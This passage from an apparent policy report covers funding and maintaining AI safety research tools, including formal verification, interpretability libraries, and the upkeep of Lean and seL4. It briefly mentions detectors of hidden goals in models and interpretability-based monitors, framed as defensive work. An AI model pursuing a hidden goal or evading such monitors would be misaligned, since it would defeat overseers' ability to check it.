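Work is most at risk of becoming redundant when it teaches a general model a skill that a computer can check, because developers can train for such skills directly. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where this kind of training works best. ARIA's cancelled machine-learning area depended partly on such skills.

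METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly gave people one of two Anthropic models and eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was small and tested a single task with an unambiguous score. Teams working on hidden-goal detectors run many experiments of roughly this kind, so they could expect some of the same benefit. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, but more code does not necessarily mean more discoveries.

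Proof checkers become more valuable as models improve, because better models produce more proofs to check. Dalrymple made this point to ARIA about its toolkit, saying that if AI companies train their next models on the tools, the tools will be worth more once those models come out. A detector of hidden goals might gain value for a different reason, because a more capable model could do more damage in pursuing a hidden goal.

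Some work takes as long as it did before AI. Power station operators still have to wait for a safe moment to change software, and people affected by a blackout still need time to discuss how much risk they will accept. This limits how much AI can shorten a whole project. Suppose half of a 36-month project is research that AI makes ten times faster, and the other half is waiting for partners, factories or regulators. The research shrinks from 18 months to 1.8, but the project still takes almost 20 months, and even infinitely fast AI would only reduce that to 18.

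Designing evaluations belongs in the same row of the table for now, given how METR's staff judged the models' attempts, but it may move later. A manager should therefore sort each part of a project separately, and again whenever a much better model comes out.

### Have developers overtaken outside programmes?

Formal verification is the best test case, because ARIA and a leading AI developer are now both working on it. On 22 October 2026, soon after ARIA announced its eight cybersecurity projects, Anthropic published *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. It describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs in them.

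That is more than ARIA's teams are likely to cover. Eight teams with seven sprints each have 56 sprints in total, so even if every sprint produced one verified component, they would finish with fewer than half as many.

But the proofs are narrower than the ones ARIA wants. One result shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, provided they run as a single thread. Larger inputs could still cause memory errors, and a program without memory errors can still give the wrong person access. Almost any program should be free of memory errors, so that requirement can be written without interviewing users. For ARIA's WireGuard example, someone has to decide which devices should be able to reach which machines, and what should happen when an employee loses a laptop.

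Anthropic and Theorem can now provide simple guarantees for more systems than ARIA's programme can, and ARIA would waste money by having its teams prove the same things about more libraries. The evidence does not show that developers will write specifications for old water systems, or pay hackers to attack the result and publish how they got in.

Outside money may also have contributed to Anthropic's result. Theorem is apparently the company that Jason Gross started after his time at Atlas Computing. If so, Atlas, a tiny non-profit, helped start work that a frontier developer later took up. That would be a success for Atlas, even though it no longer controls the work.

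In interpretability, by contrast, Lindsey announced on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's team would turn to work that can produce results within 18 months. He said that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to get, but that turning a model's internal activity into readable text was going better. Anthropic already uses tools of this kind in monitors for its working systems, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

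An outside funder could see this as a gap to fill, since a leading team has just moved away from the long-term version of the problem. It could also be a warning, because those researchers know better than almost anyone how hard the problem is. The choice of 18 months probably reflects the difficulty and a belief that time is short. A funder with more time than a company would still need to know why a new team should succeed where Anthropic's struggled. Even an 18-month plan is not very safe, since a horizon that doubles every four months grows about 23-fold in that time.

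### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to wait for better AI, which saves money but can delay the result. Suppose a job needs 24 months of a team's work at today's speed, and new models make the team three times as fast after a year. A team that starts now does half the job in the first year and the rest in four months, finishing in month 16. A team that waits a year needs only eight months of work but finishes in month 20. Waiting halves the wage bill and delays the result by four months. For urgent safety work, that will usually be a bad trade unless the job is likely to become unnecessary.

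Short cycles let a team begin at once and change its target as models improve. The horizon grows by perhaps 1.4-fold in an eight-week sprint, so a target should still make sense when the team reaches it. But ARIA's teams spend a quarter of each sprint on attack, review and negotiation. A theorist might also have nothing to show after six weeks, or even after 60, so funders who pay only for short cycles will tend to drop long-term bets, even if they don't intend to.

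This flexibility also makes jobs less secure, and someone with a permanent job may not want to leave it for a project that could end in two months. A funder could guarantee salaries for a set period without guaranteeing that the project will continue. Six months' pay for four people on £100,000 a year each would come to £200,000, or about 7% of the average award in ARIA's cybersecurity call. That seems a reasonable price for being able to stop a project without suddenly leaving its staff unpaid, and it should make managers more willing to stop one.

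Early stopping worked for ARIA in November 2025 partly because a colleague of Dalrymple's happened to suggest it. A programme could make such decisions routine by keeping a list of its hardest remaining tasks and testing every important new model on them. If a model completed half of them, the manager would have to justify continuing. This test would cost little to run, but it would be biased towards tasks that software can score. A manager might therefore stop a project once its easy parts were finished, leaving nobody to make the difficult judgements.

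Rolling calls and reserved funds both help a manager respond to unexpected developments. ARIA's Scaling Trust programme, for example, can add a team every quarter. However, a rolling call does little good if every team has to finish on the same day, because a team that joins six months before the end has time for only a small project. Teams that join later need later end dates, so the funder has to commit for longer.

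Holding money in reserve also means fewer teams can start now. If each team needs £2.5 million, a manager who holds back £20 million of a £50 million budget can fund 12 teams instead of 20. A large reserve makes sense when nobody knows which approach will work, but less sense when 20 good teams are ready. Public agencies may find reserves even harder to keep, since a finance ministry can easily mistake them for money that nobody needs.

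Computing is easier to redirect than staff. A team with a generous computing budget can switch to a better model on the day it comes out, whereas hiring a new specialist takes months. But money spent on computing can't be spent on staff, and buying access makes a safety programme a customer of the companies it may need to criticize and limits it to the models those companies choose to sell.

The most ambitious remedy is to let AI do much of the research. This works well when checking an answer takes almost no effort. If a model writes 100 proofs and 90 are wrong, the proof checker rejects the bad ones and the team keeps ten. But if it writes 100 research proposals, 90 of them useless, and an expert needs a day to judge each, the expert spends ten days for every good proposal. The research that is easiest to hand over to AI is therefore also what developers are most likely to have done already.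 For an outside programme, the largest gains may come from using AI for coding and experiments while people decide what to measure and whether to believe the results.

### The case for patience

Some of the most useful work in this field took years to show its value. DARPA funded HACMS partly because seL4 and CompCert already existed, and a programme limited to 18-month results would probably have built neither. AI models can now write proofs for real software because people spent a long time building the proof languages and checkers they use. A good definition of what it means for a model to be honest might be a similar foundation, and no current model seems close to supplying one.

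The argument has become stronger in one respect, because a better theory could do far more good than before. Such a theory used to help only the few hundred people who could understand it. Once AI systems can apply it, they might test it on thousands of models in a week.

However, longer projects are more likely to finish after developers have made the decisions the research was meant to inform. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that developers will make those decisions. A two-year project then has a 64% chance of finishing in time and a five-year project has a 33% chance, so the five-year project has to be about twice as valuable if finished in time to have the same expected value. If the chance were 50% a year, it would have to be eight times as valuable. Cotra points out that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year,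 which would leave almost no time for either project. Naam's evidence about real work is a reason to doubt that extrapolation, and a funder who takes both arguments seriously will want some projects of each length.

AI might also do this foundational work itself, and faster. That is reasonable to expect for proofs and software libraries. Programmes have less reason to neglect the choice of definitions and specifications, because it depends on judgement, where the models have improved least.

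A long project is less risky if people can use parts of it before it ends. The Lean FRO has kept its five-year mission but now plans only six months at a time, and mathematicians can benefit from its work before the mission ends in 2028. A theory group could similarly publish definitions and small tests each year, so that developers have something to use even if the complete theory comes too late.

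## Who maintains the tools when the funding ends?

An FRO or an ARPA-style programme can finish on time and still leave nothing that works a few years later, because software stops working unless someone keeps updating it. Programmers call this decay, and it happens because the systems the code depends on change.

Most research software relies on dozens of other packages. If a developer renames a function in one package, every program that uses the old name fails. A maintainer can avoid this by sticking to the old version, but that version will stop getting security fixes and may not run new AI models.

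New kinds of model are a particular problem for safety tools. TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda released in 2022, lets interpretability researchers record and alter a language model's internal activity. It originally converted every model into one standard form, so that corresponding parts had the same names. This was convenient for users, but someone had to write conversion code for each new family of models. By 2025 the maintainers were working on a version that wraps a model's original code instead, which should need less work per model.

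A tool can also lose its author, as when the doctoral student who wrote it gets a job elsewhere and nobody else understands it. Even Lean once depended on two people. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), its creator, Leonardo de Moura, and Sebastian Ullrich were the only people who added code to it for several years from 2015.

Money to replace such people is hard to find, because funders prefer new work. OpenRefine, a free program for cleaning up messy data, needs $140,000–160,000 a year for one general-purpose developer. OpenRefine's *2026 Funding Update and Budget Direction* (2026) says the project is increasingly unlikely to raise this from the funding now available, which favours well-defined technical tasks with milestones over long-term maintenance. Its last grant ended in December 2025, and the contract of the developer it funded ended two months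 later.

### What upkeep costs

The table shows an invented budget for a modest safety tool, such as a platform for interpretability experiments with a few hundred regular users. The only figure from a real case is the cost of an engineer, which is the middle of OpenRefine's range.

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Two engineers at $150,000 each | $300,000 |
| Computing, mainly to test the tool on new models | $60,000 |
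| Documentation and help for users, half a post | $60,000 |
| Security fixes and an outside review | $40,000 |
| Administration, at 10% of the rest | $46,000 |
| Total | $506,000 |

Upkeep is cheap compared with building the tool, at about 7% of what a middle-sized FRO spends in a year, but it never ends. To fund it permanently from an endowment yielding 4% a year, a donor would need about $12.7 million, more than a third of that FRO's whole budget.

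Specialist engineers cost more. In 2025 the financier Alex Gerko gave the Lean FRO $5 million. *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes the gift as paying for a three-year project with five senior staff. That is about $333,000 per person per year. At that rate, the total in the table would rise to more than $900,000.

### Lean's planned foundation

Convergent Research asks its FROs to plan their transition from the start. Marblestone and Gamick describe three kinds of permanent home: a lasting foundation (".org"), a state-supported public good (".gov") and a company (".com"). Some projects will end up in between.

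The Lean FRO announced in its 2024–25 roadmap that it aims to create a non-profit foundation modelled on the Rust and Linux foundations, which support widely used open-source software with money from organizations that depend on it. The new foundation is to take over in mid-2028, when the FRO's five years end and it disbands.

Lean has attracted users who might pay for its upkeep. Amazon uses it for several purposes, including checking the rules that keep AI agents within set limits. In July 2026 the company announced the largest donation in the Lean FRO's history. Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* gives no amount, but the gift must exceed the $5 million that Gerko and Simons Foundation International each gave earlier. Harmonic, a start-up whose mathematical AI relies on Lean, has given $300,000, according to its *Powering the Future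 of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO*. Gerko's company, XTX Markets, promised further support in autumn 2026.

The FRO had 20 engineers in May 2026 (de Moura 2026, *Lean*). If each costs as much as a staff member on Gerko's project, the foundation will need about $6.7 million a year to keep them all, which would take 22 companies giving as much as Harmonic. A smaller team might be enough if Lean changes less, and de Moura has promised that 2026 will be the last year of major changes to the language and its standard library. Fewer changes would also help users, who had to cope with 12 releases in 2025 and sometimes had to repair their proofs afterwards.

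Independence may be harder to secure than money. De Moura leads the FRO and also works for Amazon. Ullrich (2026) announced in October that he had joined &Truth, a new program verification company, as "Chief Lean Officer", while keeping his role at the FRO. Both founders now have jobs at companies with a commercial interest in how Lean develops. There is no sign that these jobs have distorted their decisions, and they keep both men in touch with demanding users. But a foundation would need clear rules about who chooses its priorities, especially if Amazon becomes its main donor.

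The Lean FRO's plan for September 2026 to February 2027 covers eight areas of work, and the transition is not among them. The founders may be preparing it separately. When the plan ends, they will have about 17 months left to settle the foundation's membership, governance and budget.

### How seL4 outlived its laboratory

The operating-system core seL4, which protected the HACMS quadcopter, has already been through such a transition. Its developers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, announced the seL4 Foundation on 8 April 2020. CSIRO's *seL4 developers create open source foundation* (2020) described it as a neutral body to fund and steer the software's development. The new foundation was hosted by the Linux Foundation, and its founding members included four companies and the University of New South Wales.

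In 2021 CSIRO decided to close the research group behind seL4. The seL4 Foundation appealed for money for a "Continuity Project" to take over the group's test equipment and immediate maintenance work. The appeal suggests that the new foundation was not ready to lose its main supporter so soon. Still, the foundation gave users an organization to unite behind, which they would otherwise have had to create during a crisis.

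Verified software has an unusual maintenance burden, because a small change to the code can invalidate part of the proof. According to *Become a Member*, the seL4 Foundation uses members' fees to rerun the proofs and a full set of tests after every change. Without this work, the proof would gradually come to describe an older program than the one users were running. The fees also pay for test hardware, the website and some new development.

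The project seems healthy, if small. In *seL4 Foundation Update* (2025), Andronick, the foundation's chief executive, reported that every supported Arm platform now had a proof, that several organizations had joined, and that the annual summit had 55 registrations. Andronick credited much of the user support to UNSW, two individuals and Proofcraft, a company that the leaders of the seL4 verification work founded to sell support and verification projects. Two of Convergent's exits therefore work together, since the foundation looks after the shared software and the company earns money from customers with special needs.

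Even a successful foundation may have to leave its host organization. In *heads-up regarding seL4 Foundation memberships cancellations*, Andronick (2025) told the Linux Foundation in November 2025 that seL4 was setting up its own legal entity "for strategic reasons". The move was to take a year. Existing members would not renew through the Linux Foundation for 2026, and the seL4 Foundation would spend the money it still held there.

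### Public services, companies and existing foundations

A publicly funded host suits tools that need expensive equipment as well as code. NNsight, an interpretability library from Northeastern University, lets researchers inspect and change a model's internal activity without converting the model first. The university also runs the National Deep Inference Fabric, where people can run NNsight experiments on open models too large for their own computers. The US National Science Foundation gave the service $9 million in 2024. This solves the problem of access for as long as the grant lasts. After that, the service will need a permanent budget line, user fees or another grant.

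Inspect is in a stronger position because its owner needs it every day. The UK's AI Security Institute built Inspect to run tests on AI models, published it in May 2024, and has since developed it with Meridian Labs, a non-profit. If a new model breaks Inspect, the institute's own testers will want it fixed, so outside users benefit from maintenance that the government would pay for anyway. The institute's needs could change, or a future government could cut its budget, although the open licence would let others continue the work.

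Commercial exits bring in more money but protect the public good less. Merge Labs, for example, was co-founded by the head of Forest Neurotech, a brain-interface FRO. Its investors expect a return and may not want the company to maintain free tools for competitors. Selling support, as Proofcraft does, conflicts less with open access, but it works best when customers have a lot at stake and large budgets. Defence contractors fit that description better than university interpretability groups do.

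The software from GARD, DARPA's programme on inputs that fool AI models, shows why it helps to use a project that an outside organisation already maintains. IBM had released the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences, in 2018 and gave it to a branch of the Linux Foundation in 2020. GARD's researchers improved it, but it did not depend on them alone, and its maintainers were still publishing new versions in 2025, after the programme had ended. Armory, by contrast, was test software that a contractor built for GARD's own evaluations. It ran each test in a sealed package with fixed versions of everything the test needed. This makes old results easier to repeat, but the contents still go out of date, and Armory lost its main customer when GARD ended.

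An AI developer could also take over a tool. It would have plenty of engineers and an immediate use for the software, but outsiders might doubt a safety test or proof checker owned by a company whose products it is used to evaluate. Amazon employs Lean's creator and could presumably have built up its own team, but it chose to support Lean through an independent non-profit. Its executives gave a similar reason, telling Computer Weekly that a proof is easier to trust when people can examine the tools behind it. For safety tools, a developer is therefore more useful as a donor or contributor than as the owner.

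Foundations of this kind rely on voluntary funding from users. The Rust Foundation aims, for 2026 to 2028, to get the governments and companies that benefit most from Rust to invest in its maintenance. Rust is one of the most popular programming languages in the world, and its foundation still has to list this as an aim, which suggests that raising money to maintain a small safety tool will be much harder.

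### Do coding agents make upkeep cheaper?

AI coding agents can now do a lot of routine maintenance. If a package renames a function, an agent can find every use of the old name, change it and run the tests. Suppose such tasks take half of the two engineers' time in the invented budget, and agents make them five times as fast. That would cut the engineers' work by 40% and the yearly total from $506,000 to about $374,000, before the cost of the agents. The other half, which includes deciding what to support and whether to trust a stranger's contribution, would take as long as before.

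Lean's recent experience provides mixed evidence. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents have become very good at finding flaws in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs. A kernel flaw is serious because it could let Lean accept a false theorem. The FRO published two reports on such problems in August 2026 and has been strengthening the kernel since.

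AI also helped with the repair. Anthropic's Claude wrote a new checker, con-leche, and a proof that it can never accept a contradiction, provided that the set theory behind the proof is consistent. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 100 seconds and executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. A bug in Lean's compiler could still undermine con-leche, so the FRO's Joachim Breitner used AI to translate it into another language, Rust, and proved that the two versions correspond.

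A few years ago this work might have taken a specialist team much longer. AI has made the software more trustworthy, but not obviously cheaper to maintain. Breitner supervised the work heavily, and Lean now ships with four extra checkers that someone has to keep up to date.

Agents also change which features are worth maintaining. Users often request a debugger, a tool for tracing errors, but the Lean FRO has decided not to build one because agents are already good at isolating bugs. However, it now has to make its error messages and documentation work for agents as well as people, and it is turning an interface for agents into a finished product.

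The savings will probably be largest for software with a reliable automatic check. If an agent repairs a proof after a change to the code, the proof checker can confirm the repair. Interpretability tools are harder to maintain this way. After an update, a tool might read a model's activity from the wrong layer and still produce plausible numbers, and the tests would pass unless someone had written one for that error. A safety researcher could then unknowingly publish a wrong result.

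### Which tools deserve to survive?

There is less reason to preserve every tool when software takes less work to write. If an agent can write a new plotting tool in an afternoon, nobody needs a foundation to maintain the old one. Tools that many people have built on are much harder to replace. A new proof language might be better than Lean, but it would start without Mathlib, which contains more than a million lines of mathematics, and without the people who know how to extend it.

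Most research tools never reach that position, and maintaining them all would waste money. Suppose a programme produces ten tools, of which people use three, and each costs as much to maintain as the one in the table. Five years of maintenance would cost about $25 million for all ten, but under $8 million for the three in use. Ending maintenance of the other seven would also free skilled engineers for other work.

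It makes sense to take some of the decisions early. An open licence, a named owner for the project's accounts and documentation that a newcomer can follow all take much less work at the start than after the original developers have left. Early planning also forces a team to find out who would miss its product. However, a team can become attached to the foundation it plans to set up, just as it can to its original goal, and its staff have an interest in creating permanent jobs for themselves. Rodriques told FAS that FROs should generally "spin down or spin out" after their first term, so closure is a legitimate outcome of the model.

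A funder could combine the two approaches by planning for a transition at the start and deciding, about a year before the funding ends, which tools should get one. Download counts alone would be a poor guide, because a tool that five government testers use to decide whether a model is safe matters more than one that 5,000 students try once. The funder could ask the main users whether they would contribute money or staff, and what they would do if the tool disappeared.

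Tools that fail this test still need to be shut down properly. The team can publish a final version with its data and instructions, list known faults and say clearly that nobody will fix new ones. Abandoned software that people still trust is more dangerous than software that has been publicly retired, particularly if it is used to protect a network or evaluate an AI model.

### The Safeguarded AI toolkit

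Safeguarded AI has just over a year to make these decisions. The programme ends in late 2027, and the teams building the main software are due to finish in August or September. ARIA says work in the tooling area will by default be open-source or under similarly permissive licences, so that researchers, start-ups and AI companies can build on it. Some applications may remain proprietary if that helps get them into use.

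ARIA expects the most important uses of the toolkit to come after the programme. If so, nearly all of its value depends on somebody maintaining it. Yet in its May 2026 thesis, ARIA was still trying to answer questions about stewardship, including maintenance, documentation, standards, governance and how to build a community of contributors. It did not name a future owner or set aside money for upkeep, and it described the tooling area as already fully funded.

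An open licence lets anyone take over the toolkit, but nobody has to. The proof checker needs a maintainer most urgently because every guarantee in the system depends on it. As Lean's experience over the summer showed, AI agents will look for and find flaws in such a program. Someone has to receive reports of these flaws, fix the checker quickly and tell users which proofs to recheck. Someone also has to decide who may change the checker, since an attacker who altered it could make insecure software appear to be proven secure.

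AI companies might eventually pay, especially if they train their models on the toolkit, as Dalrymple hopes. But Amazon made its large gift to the Lean FRO 13 years after de Moura began writing Lean, when several Amazon products already relied on it. The toolkit will have been finished for only a few months when ARIA's money stops, so it will need a sponsor for the years before any company might pay.

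Upkeep at £500,000 a year for five years would cost £2.5 million, or about 4% of the programme's £59 million budget. ARIA could offer this money to an existing organization, such as Lean's future foundation if the two systems prove compatible, or to a new one with paying members, like seL4's foundation. It could release the money year by year and stop if hardly anyone was using the toolkit. The new owner should start work before the original engineers leave in the summer of 2027, while they can still explain how the software works.
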